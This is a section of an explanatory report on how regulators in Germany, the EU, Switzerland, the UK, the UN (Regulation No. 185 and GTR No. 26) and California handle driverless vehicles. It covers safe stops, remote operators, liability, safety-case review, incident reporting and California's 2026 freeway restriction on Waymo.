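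The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, adding requirements for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometers per hour, and adapting several definitions to the UN's evolving framework. It did not change the remote operator's role. Valet parking is the first use for which the Commission is lifting a cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, while robotaxis remain under the cap. Member states may still regulate how driverless vehicles operate on their roads, so Germany can keep its own conditions for operating areas.

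### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, adopted in December 2024, calls the supervisor an operator. According to Kröger and Brettin, the operator checks the maneuvers the vehicle proposes for returning to traffic and accepts one or chooses between several. If the ADS cannot drive away by itself, only a person on site with a remote control may move the vehicle.

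| | Germany | EU | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | Technical supervisor | Remote or on-board operator, if the safety concept has one | Operator |
| What ends a safe stop | The supervisor, after an investigation | Self-checks, an operator, or both | The operator accepts or selects a maneuver |
| Moving a car at low speed after a failure | A person in the car or within 6 meters of it | The ADS itself, at the operator's request, or a person within 10 meters | A person on site with a remote control |

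The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the main responsibility to an organization. Some authorized vehicles will be able to make journeys without a "user in charge", a person in the vehicle who could take over. These journeys need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This approach suits fleet-wide failures better than the German model, because a company can be held accountable for its staffing levels and emergency plans, which a single supervisor has little control over. However, the German model makes it much easier to identify the person who approved a particular maneuver.

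The government announced in 2025 that it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026. The operator's detailed duties depend on regulations made under the Act. In the meantime, companies can use BSI Flex 1887, a 2025 guide on human factors in remote operation. Kröger and Brettin cite its requirements for remote operators and their organizations.

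### Leaving a safe stop

All of these rules describe how a vehicle gets into a safe stop in much more detail than how it gets out, a gap that Kröger and Brettin identified. They argue that the right way out depends on why the vehicle stopped. The table groups the causes they list and adds a question for the operator about each.

| Group | Examples | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the vehicle | Accident, faulty hardware or software, power failure, violent interference by passengers | Can the car still drive safely? |
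| Lost radio link | Long outage, dead spot, cyberattack | Is the link back, and will it last? |
| Changed surroundings | Flash ice, fog bank, flooding, roadworks with special signals | Have the conditions passed? |
| Limit of the operational design domain (ODD) | Nobody takes over at the edge of the ODD, or the sensors give no reliable information | Is the car back inside its ODD? |
| Not considered in the design | A combination of events that nobody imagined, or a known hazard stronger than assumed | What happened? |

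The causes in the last row are the hardest to resolve. If nobody anticipated the event, the car's self-check has no test for what went wrong and may report that everything is fine. A rain shower, by contrast, ends by itself, and the operator only has to judge whether another is about to start.

One of Kröger and Brettin's five trees of questions starts from a failure of the internal power supply. Applied to a car on a motorway, the questions they raise lead through these steps:

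1. The operator finds out what state the car is in. A car with no power at all may send no data, so the operator needs information from someone on the spot.
2. A health check shows whether the cause is gone. If it is, the car can rejoin traffic. The operator may still keep it on the shoulder, because pulling out from a standstill among fast cars can be more dangerous than waiting.
3. If the fault remains, the next step depends on where the car is. On the shoulder, the operator can leave it there and arrange its removal. If even the shoulder is too dangerous, the car might limp to the next exit or parking area. In a traffic lane, the operator checks whether the car can limp to the shoulder.
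4. Before any move, the operator considers whether it could make matters worse. Besides a dropped link or a swerve, Kröger and Brettin mention that other drivers may have adjusted to a stationary car and be confused when it moves.

The hardest case to handle is a partial failure, such as when the main power supply fails but the backup works. The car can steer and brake as well as before, but one more fault would leave it without power. Driving two kilometers to an exit may be reasonable, but finishing a 40-kilometer trip probably isn't. Kröger and Brettin find that the rules don't specify how to handle such cases.

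Their criticism of Germany is too harsh on some points. The German ordinance does address removing a defective vehicle, although they write that there is no information on this at all. After a defect, a person must drive the vehicle manually until it has been properly repaired. If the stop endangers traffic, the vehicle must leave the road without delay, and the supervisor investigates afterward using the stored data. However, the ordinance gives no way to compare the risk of moving the vehicle with the risk of leaving it in place, and unlike Shanghai's rules, it sets no time limit in minutes.

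The German approach is also slow because a person has to reach the car, whereas the EU rules let the ADS drive to a nearby place at up to 6 kilometers per hour if the operator requests it. The section on safe stops used an invented risk of 0.01 injury crashes per hour for a car stopped in a dangerous lane. At that rate, a 45-minute wait for a field worker causes 0.0075 expected injury crashes, so moving to the shoulder is better unless the move has more than about a 1 in 130 chance of injuring someone. On a quiet street, where being stopped is far less dangerous, waiting for a person makes much more sense.

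The EU rules have a different weakness. They let software end a stop after checking itself, whereas Kröger and Brettin point out that ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes operation. A human check adds little except delay when a vehicle has stopped for a passing fog bank, but it is essential after a collision or an event the system was not designed for, because the software that misjudged the situation would otherwise also decide whether it was over.

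In the worst case, neither staying put nor moving is acceptable, and the operator has little time to choose. Kröger and Brettin note that this decision could create legal problems for the operator. They suggest that vehicles avoid places where they could not make an acceptable stop, which would make such decisions rarer.

### Who pays when a supervisor approves a bad maneuver

Suppose a German supervisor approves a path around a van and the car hits a cyclist while following that path. The cyclist would normally claim first against the car's keeper, who is liable for harm from the vehicle's operation even without fault. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, technical defects generally don't qualify. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so compensation doesn't have to wait until it's clear whether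 the supervisor or the software was wrong. For automated driving, the liability limit for injuries is 10 million euros, twice the usual amount.

The cyclist could also sue the supervisor, but would have to show at least negligence. Ordinary drivers are in a worse position, because German law presumes them at fault until they prove otherwise. The difference seems fair, since a supervisor sees the scene through cameras and the car is supposed to refuse dangerous maneuvers.

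That duty to refuse may also make the manufacturer liable. If the car's sensors detected the cyclist but the software drove on, the product was arguably defective. An insurer that has paid the cyclist can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the research service reports that such claims often fail because a specific breach of duty in complex software is hard to prove. A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

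These rules partly address Koopman's concern about "accountability laundering", in which a company blames the machine and nobody pays, because in Germany somebody has to pay regardless of who made the mistake. They do less to prevent Elish's "moral crumple zone", because the supervisor is still the easiest person to blame after a crash, even if the company gave that person too many cars and too little time.

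### Vehicles approved so far

On 27 April 2026, the KBA told the parliament's research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit, nearly five years after the law passed. It had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or Level 4 functions, as well as two Level 3 systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they would drop these systems because of high costs and low demand. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz planned to put Level 4 robotaxis into service in Germany in 2026.

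*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, calls the 2022 ordinance a milestone but says the move from testing to regular operation has stalled. The research service found that companies and earlier studies mostly attribute this to the lack of internationally harmonized rules, which keeps manufacturers from selling the same vehicle in enough countries. The demands on supervisors are a smaller complaint.

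The tests have produced little evidence about remote supervision because the ordinance normally requires a technical supervisor on site when a company tests a Level 4 vehicle. A supervisor on site can hear a passenger shout, look under the car and press a stop button without a radio link. The 2021 law was written for a qualified person supervising from far away with nobody in the car, and that arrangement had no track record in regular German service by April 2026.

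## The 2026 UN regulation and how its safety claims are checked

Companies in Germany mostly blame the slow arrival of Level 4 vehicles on the lack of internationally harmonized rules. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of such rules for vehicles at Level 3 and above. Under both, manufacturers prove safety mainly with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and much less with fixed tests.

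### Two treaties, one set of requirements

The forum voted twice because its members belong to two vehicle treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose parties mostly approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The technical requirements are the same, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The table combines that article with *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm blog Inside Global Tech.

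| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement, with 62 parties, including EU countries and Japan | 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada |
| Vote | Unanimous, with over half of the parties voting | 13 countries in favor |
| Legal effect | Binding on the parties that apply it | A template for national rules |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
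| Do other parties accept an approval? | Yes | No |

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote. A party can, however, accept the regulation and decline to apply it from that date.

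GTR No. 26 has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. Parties to the 1998 agreement should start that process, and a country that decides it cannot adopt the text has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the GTR, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. China told the drafters that its national rules build on the GTR draft and add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

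### A stop that reduces the risk

The UN texts replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which has the same abbreviation, MRC. An annex kept the old wording until shortly before the vote, when the drafters changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. The summaries of these edits include no explanation, but one plausible reason is that "minimal" suggests the vehicle has found the safest state available, while "mitigated" means only that stopping has reduced the risk, which is much easier to prove.

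A British paper on open questions, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), gives examples of situations that can require a fallback to an MRC: collisions, faults, departure from the operational design domain (ODD), a failed handover to the person in the car, and remote termination, in which someone disables the system from a distance. The examples do not include a lost radio link, which German law covers explicitly. A manufacturer could presumably cover this case by making a working link part of the ODD.

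According to an April 2026 SAE International paper, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. The manufacturer has to design the vehicle to seek a safe place to stop, but because the wording is "aim to," a vehicle that tries to reach the shoulder but stops in its lane has not necessarily broken the rule.

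The requirements specify when a vehicle must reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under a passage proposed for the official guidance, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle would be expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, past a highway exit or in the nearest parking spot.

Under this passage, how a vehicle comes to a stop may depend on its capabilities as well as the situation. That is closer to Smith's attainable condition than to his expected one, because a car with poor backup systems could make a worse stop and still fit the description. German law is stricter because it requires stopping in the safest possible place, and China's new standard makes stopping at the roadside the normal aim.

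The guidance is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently and adds no obligations. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That would be more than a month after No. 185 takes effect, so the first authorities to receive an application may have to work from a draft.

The January draft of the GTR was stricter about collisions. It required a vehicle that has collided to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted in comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for the American car industry. This is close to Koopman's advice after the Cruise crash, and it would have forbidden the pullover in which the car dragged the woman trapped under it.

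The Alliance objects that emergency workers can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. That is a serious problem on a motorway, where a car with a scratched bumper might have to wait in a middle lane for a police officer. On a slow city street, the rule does little harm beyond blocking some traffic.

### Features with and without a fallback user

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules divide automated driving features into two classes. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, and the system must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to an MRC. An ADSF-2 feature needs no fallback user.

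The classes correspond roughly to Level 3 and Level 4 in SAE's J3016, but the UN rules require ADSF-1 to reach an MRC by itself, which J3016 does not require of a Level 3 system. The classes differ in whether the design relies on a person, so an authority can classify a feature without first deciding whether its stops are good enough. This avoids the circular definition that Smith found in J3016.

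Some of the draft guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for the MRC because ADSF-1 features have a fallback user. SAE proposed correcting this in its April paper. It argued that both classes must aim for a safe location, and that an ADSF-2 feature may be installed in a car carrying people even though it does not depend on them.

SAE's position seems right, and there is even a case for a higher standard for ADSF-2. Someone who dozed through a request to take over may wake up and drive a stopped ADSF-1 car out of its lane, but an empty robotaxi has to wait for remote staff or a tow truck. *T* in the formula from the section on safe stops is therefore likely to be longer for the robotaxi, so where it stops matters more.

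Experts in the drafting group concluded that they had not fully explored how the fallbacks of the two classes differ. They recommended leaving the explanation out of the guidance until the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Checking a claim about a sensor failure

Suppose a manufacturer applies for approval of a driverless car and claims that it always reaches a safe stop. The authority would want to examine cases such as a sensor failure on a highway. The car is in the middle of three lanes at 100 kilometers per hour when its forward lidar stops working, but its cameras and radar still work.

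The car slows to 60 kilometers per hour, moves over twice to reach the shoulder, and brakes to a stop. If it brakes gently, at 2 meters per second squared, and each sideways move takes six seconds, the whole maneuver takes about 26 seconds and 390 meters. Waiting for a gap in traffic adds to both.

The authority first examines the manufacturer, which must have a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which it finds and handles hazards during development and after the vehicles are on the road. Sidley reports that the system must include periodic independent audits, both internal and external. For example, auditors could check whether lidar failure is on the list of hazards, who can delay a launch because of it, and whether the lidar supplier has to report design changes.

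Auditors can discover that nobody was responsible for sensor failures, but they can't confirm from an audit that the car will reach the shoulder, because a well-run company can still design a bad fallback. The Alliance also complains that the draft does not clearly specify what qualifications auditors need or how often they must visit.

The safety case deals with the car itself. It consists of claims, arguments and evidence that must show the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer might break its claim about the lidar into four parts, one for each premise of the safety argument.

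| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects the failure within half a second | Track tests in which engineers disconnect the lidar |
| Cameras and radar are good enough for the next 26 seconds, plus any wait for a gap | Simulations, checked against track tests |
| The car stops in its lane only when reaching the shoulder would be more dangerous | Simulations with a blocked or missing shoulder |
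| Someone learns of the stop and clears it quickly | Staffing plans and response times |

No evidence can show that a car never fails, so the manufacturer cannot support a claim that it will "always" stop. The manufacturer will instead have to claim something like "fewer than one failed stop in 1,000 lidar failures" and argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. An independent reviewer must also examine the safety case, but the Alliance points out that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer.

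Most test runs are simulated. The manufacturer can simulate 10,000 lidar failures in light and heavy traffic, in rain, and with a broken-down truck on the shoulder. The results are useful only if the simulation imitates the remaining sensors well. For example, a camera facing a low sun might miss the truck once the lidar has failed. If the simulated sun is too dim, all 10,000 runs contain the same error.

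The rules therefore require manufacturers to show that they understand the limits of their simulation tools and that the tools are credible. In this case, engineers could repeat some of the simulated failures on a track and compare the stopping positions. The Alliance calls these provisions "extremely prescriptive" because they cover the qualifications of individual staff who work with the tools.

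On the track, engineers can disconnect the lidar at full speed and observe how the car responds. This is a simple test of an easily detected fault, since a disconnected sensor sends no data. A lidar half covered in slush keeps sending plausible but incomplete data, and the software may not detect the problem. A good test program would include both faults.

Even if the car reaches the shoulder in all 30 track tests, its true failure rate could be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 by track tests alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

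The European Commission's proposed guidance lets the manufacturer decide what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify their number, and it removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Removing the reference makes some sense because simulations also count as evidence, but it leaves an authority with no agreed way to reject 30 tests as too few.

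Road tests add little evidence about this claim. No responsible company would switch off a lidar in dense highway traffic, and real failures are rare. If a lidar fails once in 10,000 driving hours, 100 test cars that each drive 10 hours a day will have about one failure every ten days, and many of those failures will happen on quiet roads. Road tests are more useful for checking whether the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

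The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. The draft GTR makes these tests optional for each country and does not define their scenarios precisely. To check the lidar claim, an authority would do best to choose conditions the manufacturer did not test, such as a shoulder that narrows halfway through the maneuver.

After approval, a recorder in the car stores safety-related data from the automated driving system (ADS). Sidley notes that the data must be protected against manipulation and be in a standard format, and that the manufacturer must explain how to interpret it. If a lidar fails on a highway, investigators should be able to find out when the system detected the failure and how it responded. It is less clear how much a car must record after it has stopped, an open question in the British paper.

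The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report certain events to the authorities. The draft thresholds for "critical occurrences" include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance thinks these are too broad because they might cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, or a car that needs towing because a minor bump damaged a sensor.

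### Stops that need no report

The events manufacturers must report include a failure to reach an MRC when one is necessary. But in another April 2026 paper, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches an MRC in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. SAE also noted that no report is required when the vehicle reaches an MRC but conflicts with other traffic occur during it.

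SAE seems to have raised this to keep the guidance from demanding more than the regulation does. It was right on that point, since the guidance may not add obligations. But this leaves a serious gap, because the missing reports concern the stops that the third premise of the safety argument depends on.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 lidar failures in a year. In 700 cases the car reaches the shoulder, in 295 it stops in its lane, and in five it keeps driving. The manufacturer has to report only those five as failures to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), so it can correctly state that 99.5 percent of its fallbacks succeeded.

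If each stopped vehicle waits half an hour and faces the invented risks from the section on safe stops, the 295 lane stops would lead to about 1.5 injury crashes on average, and the 700 shoulder stops to about 0.1. The authorities would probably hear about an injury, because injuries have their own reporting threshold. But unless they asked for the data, they would learn about the pattern of lane stops only after somebody had been hurt.

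A report could avoid the undefined word "unsafe" by recording facts, such as whether the vehicle stopped in a travel lane and for how long. California's utilities commission similarly counted stops of at least two minutes during the San Francisco blackout. Manufacturers would have more events to report, but the software already tracks which lane the vehicle is in and how long it has been stopped.

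### Undefined remote functions

The draft regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The document summarizes a proposal to define remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention in the next version, and to state which parts of remote support the regulation covers.

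The draft also used both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". At first, the guidance stated only that the group had not agreed on definitions. A later proposal, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, states that the two terms mean the same thing. Both refer to cases in which the ADS needs support with a tactical decision, such as whether to cross a solid line to pass a van, but continues to do all the driving.

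By that reading, neither term covers Tesla's remote driving. An authority can probably work this out, but it might still disagree with manufacturers about less obvious cases, such as Waymo's tool for prompting a stuck car to creep out of a lane.

In October 2026, Britain proposed sorting remote support into four categories: termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. Fleet management means observing vehicles without driving them. Britain recommended agreeing on definitions first, in a supplement that adds no requirements.

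It also suggests that later requirements could cover how a vehicle must perform when it expects remote support and does not get it. Such requirements would address the failure in San Francisco, where answers came too late, and possibly the one in Wuhan, where the cars may have lost their connection. Until they exist, authorities have to check each manufacturer's safety case to see how its vehicles would perform without the expected support.

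### The second phase

The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments. It expects to submit intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada, France and Japan jointly chair a separate series of workshops on applying the rules, which began on 15 October 2026.

Several proposals from October concern the stop. Britain's paper on open questions covers how to define an MRC, how to assess its risk, and what a vehicle must do afterward. Kröger and Brettin found this last topic missing from existing rules.

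Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want stricter handover requirements for vehicles with a fallback user. If the user were not properly engaged when the handover time ran out, the ADS would have to abandon the handover and fall back to an MRC. The ADS would also reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could take back control if the vehicle became unsafe.

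Another British paper reports that some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A requirement that nobody has to check may have little effect, so the mismatch may be more than an editorial problem. The paper lists three options for the assessment section, which are to align it with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

Japan raised a harder problem with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. In the lidar example, the manufacturer supports its claims about detection and steering to the shoulder separately. A single model makes it much harder to separate these steps or to find out afterward which one failed. Japan proposes identifying such issues first and considering new requirements later.

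The European Commission is studying measurements that could give warning before anyone gets hurt. Its researchers tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American driving study. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The current rules do not require reports of conflicts during an MRC, and a measure of near misses around stopped vehicles could help fill that gap.

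### Goals or fixed tests

The UN rules require a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and they leave the manufacturer to show how it meets that goal. This differs from a fixed test, in which an authority drives a car at a set speed, switches off a sensor and measures where the car stops.

The best argument for setting goals rather than prescribing tests is that drafters can't write a test for every event. For example, the test procedures in ISO 23793-1 do not cover how a vehicle detects that it needs to stop, so a car could pass them and still drive on with a failed lidar. Before October 2023, a standard test would probably not have included a person trapped under a car that had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. A good reviewer might at least ask what happens if the software misjudges a collision.

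Manufacturers can tune a vehicle to a known test, and a test written for a highway truck may be useless for a shuttle in a town center. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supports the GTR's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. This less prescriptive approach also made it easier for countries with very different approval systems to agree on one text.

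The carmakers' Alliance supports adopting the GTR but raises the strongest objections. It argues that nobody has defined in measurable terms how well a competent and careful human drives, and that "reasonably foreseeable" situations have no limit, so a manufacturer never knows when it has tested enough. It also claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR requires.

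The Alliance has an interest in weaker oversight. It prefers the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and wants to let them use internal reviewers. If authorities cannot judge a safety case, training them or adding simpler tests would be better than relying on the manufacturer's word alone.

Mutual recognition makes the capacity problem worse because, under the 1958 agreement, an approval from one country counts in the others. A safety case leaves far more to the reviewer's judgment than a braking test does, so a manufacturer could apply to the least demanding authority. Switzerland asked whether the powers that one paragraph of the draft gives approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval. Britain replied that they apply only to the authority granting it.

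A few fixed tests could set a minimum standard without replacing the safety case. For example, an authority could disconnect a car's main forward sensor on a track, with light traffic and a clear shoulder, and require the car to stop outside the travel lanes every time. Ten runs would take about a day and need no expertise in simulation. They would catch a car that always stops in its lane, which the present rules might allow, but they would not prove that a car is safe. A car that fails one time in ten still has about a 35 percent chance of passing all ten runs.

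## California's 2026 rules and other oversight in the United States

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer decides how much testing is enough. California also uses safety cases, but it adds minimum test distances and gives companies deadlines, in seconds and minutes, for responding to emergency services. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others followed over several months.

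### From a test driver to a public service

A company must test its vehicles with a person in the driver's seat, then without one, before it can apply for "deployment", which means running the vehicles outside a test program. For a car, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 miles on public roads with a test driver before driverless testing can begin. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before deployment.

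Heavy trucks, which the state previously barred, need 500,000 test miles at each stage. Up to 400,000 of those can be driven in other states if the company files the reports California requires. A company has to test a car for another 25,000 miles before it adds a new area or type of road, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

Few companies get past testing with a driver, the first stage. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit for it, down from a high of 58, and six have received a permit to test without a driver.

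These distances can expose common faults but not rare ones. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco would recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a car has only about a 1 percent chance of having such a collision in the 100,000 miles it takes to complete both stages, and a truck has about a 10 percent chance in its million miles.

The company therefore has to cover rare events in its safety case. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department wants a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, because the full evidence may be too technical and voluminous to submit. This makes the review manageable but lets the company choose what reviewers see first. The department can request more information and consult outside experts. It grants a deployment permit only if satisfied that the vehicles pose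 no "unreasonable risk", a term that, according to Inside Global Tech, the rules do not define.

### What the rules require of a stop

California's definition of a minimal risk condition (MRC) closely follows SAE's, so Smith's worry about copying that definition into law applies here.

The deployment rules partly make up for this. A company must describe how its vehicle makes a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, including how it moves a safe distance from the active travel lanes "to the extent practicable". As with the proposed UN guidance, a car with poor backup systems might satisfy this wording, but the department could still reject the design before granting a permit.

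The rules also require continuous monitoring of the vehicle and its radio link over a redundant communications network. The company must explain what the vehicle does if the link fails, but unlike in Germany, the vehicle does not have to stop. It may finish its trip during a network outage if the department accepts the explanation. Redundant networks would not protect against the failure of a server that they share.

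### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Anyone who steers a vehicle remotely needs a state permit. Applicants must have held a driver's license for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. They must have no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. The crash condition would not have excluded the operators in Tesla's last three remote-driving crashes, which damaged only property. Companies must also explain how they will keep remote drivers from becoming tired.

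Remote assistants do not need a state permit, but they must hold a valid driver's license. The company must also train and certify them for each type of request, as Waymo already does. The rules do not specify which country must have issued the license, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines could apparently qualify with Philippine licenses.

California's rules require a company to describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but they set no minimum. Before the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could have given a reasonable description based on smaller outages. To learn whether that plan covered a larger one, a reviewer would have had to ask what would happen if a third of the city lost power at once.

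Both kinds of remote staff must be able to stop the vehicle in its current path and keep it there. This helps a firefighter who needs a car to stay still, but it can leave the car in a traffic lane. The sections on remote staff contain no rule like Germany's, which requires a vehicle to refuse a dangerous maneuver.

### Why obstruction became a safety matter

SAE defines a minimal risk condition (MRC) by whether it reduces the risk of a crash. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon and colleagues argue that a stop is no longer safe once other people need the road. The robotaxi that reportedly blocked an ambulance near the Austin shooting was stationary and hit nobody, so it could meet SAE's definition even if it delayed treatment for people with gunshot wounds.

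Any broken-down car can block an ambulance, but an isolated breakdown seldom does. If emergency vehicles use a street once every ten hours on average, a car that blocks it for ten minutes has a less than 2 percent chance of being in the way, but if they use it every 15 minutes during a disaster, the chance is almost 50 percent.

Disasters can also make driverless cars stop more often, as the San Francisco blackout did, so a company that uses data from ordinary days to estimate the danger of a stop will badly underestimate it.

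Under California's rules, the department can refuse or suspend a permit over an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last phrase can cover a robotaxi that delays an ambulance by blocking its way, as well as the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian after hitting her.

### Thirty seconds to answer and two minutes to send an order

The emergency duties implement Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, and apply from 1 July 2026. The San Francisco blackout happened after the law was passed, but it shows what the duties are for.

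A company must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever its vehicles are on the road, and remote staff who understand the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. An official standing beside a car must be able to reach these staff just as quickly through a voice device. The staff must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. During the blackout, one call from dispatchers to Waymo lasted 53 minutes.

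If a car has lost power, though, the person who answers the telephone can only send a crew to move it. Unlike Shanghai's rules, these duties include no deadline for the crew's arrival.

Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that driverless vehicles must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to send the order to its fleet, but the vehicles can take longer to leave. A car half a mile from the edge of the area, driving at 15 miles per hour, needs another two minutes to get out, for a total of up to four. On the day of the blackout, the first fire crew reached a burning building in about four minutes.

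A car that is already stuck cannot comply with a geofencing order. Geofencing mostly helps by keeping other cars out, which matters a lot when an incident lasts for hours. It works best if officials send the message early and make the area large.

The two-minute requirement covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds. Heavier driverless trucks are exempt, but their operators must still answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

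### What companies have to report

California used to collect reports of "disengagements", the times a test driver switched off the automated driving system (ADS), even as a precaution. The California DMV dropped these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A cautious company whose drivers often took over could look worse than a careless one.

Companies now file monthly reports of each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. They must include a failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. The new measure is more relevant to safety, but it leaves more to the company's judgment. If a test driver takes over as the car heads toward a row of cones, one company might call this a malfunction and another a precaution.

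Companies that test driverless vehicles must also report "immobilizations". For each one, the report gives:

- the time, the place and the speed limit of the road;
- how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, and how it was finally moved;
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, a police or fire station, or an emergency scene;
- whether it stopped on railroad tracks;
- whether another of the company's vehicles was stuck within 50 meters.

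These reports go a long way toward filling the gap in the UN rules on stops in dangerous places.

However, a stop counts as an immobilization only if it happens in an active travel lane and ends with someone retrieving the vehicle or driving it, on the spot or remotely. Fewer than 64 of the 1,593 stops that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco blackout would have met this definition, so a report of immobilizations alone would have left out nearly all of them.

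The definition could also distort comparisons between companies. A stop counts as an immobilization if a Tesla operator steers the stuck car out of a lane, but apparently not if a Waymo agent suggests a path and the car follows it, although the form's answers include "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". Counting every stop longer than two minutes would treat both companies alike.

### The freeway restriction on Waymo

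The rules let the department restrict where, when and in what numbers a company's vehicles drive, instead of suspending its whole permit as it did with Cruise in 2023. If the department finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish, the restriction applies at once. The company can demand a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

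The department used this power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The table's events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and those for October and November come from Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
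|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on its cars, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| From 1 October | Eleven cars enter closed freeway lanes |
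| 9 November | Three of those eleven do so, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive to reduce the risk |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

The department cited two recent incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car that drove into a construction zone in May, told CBS News that he could see signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up.

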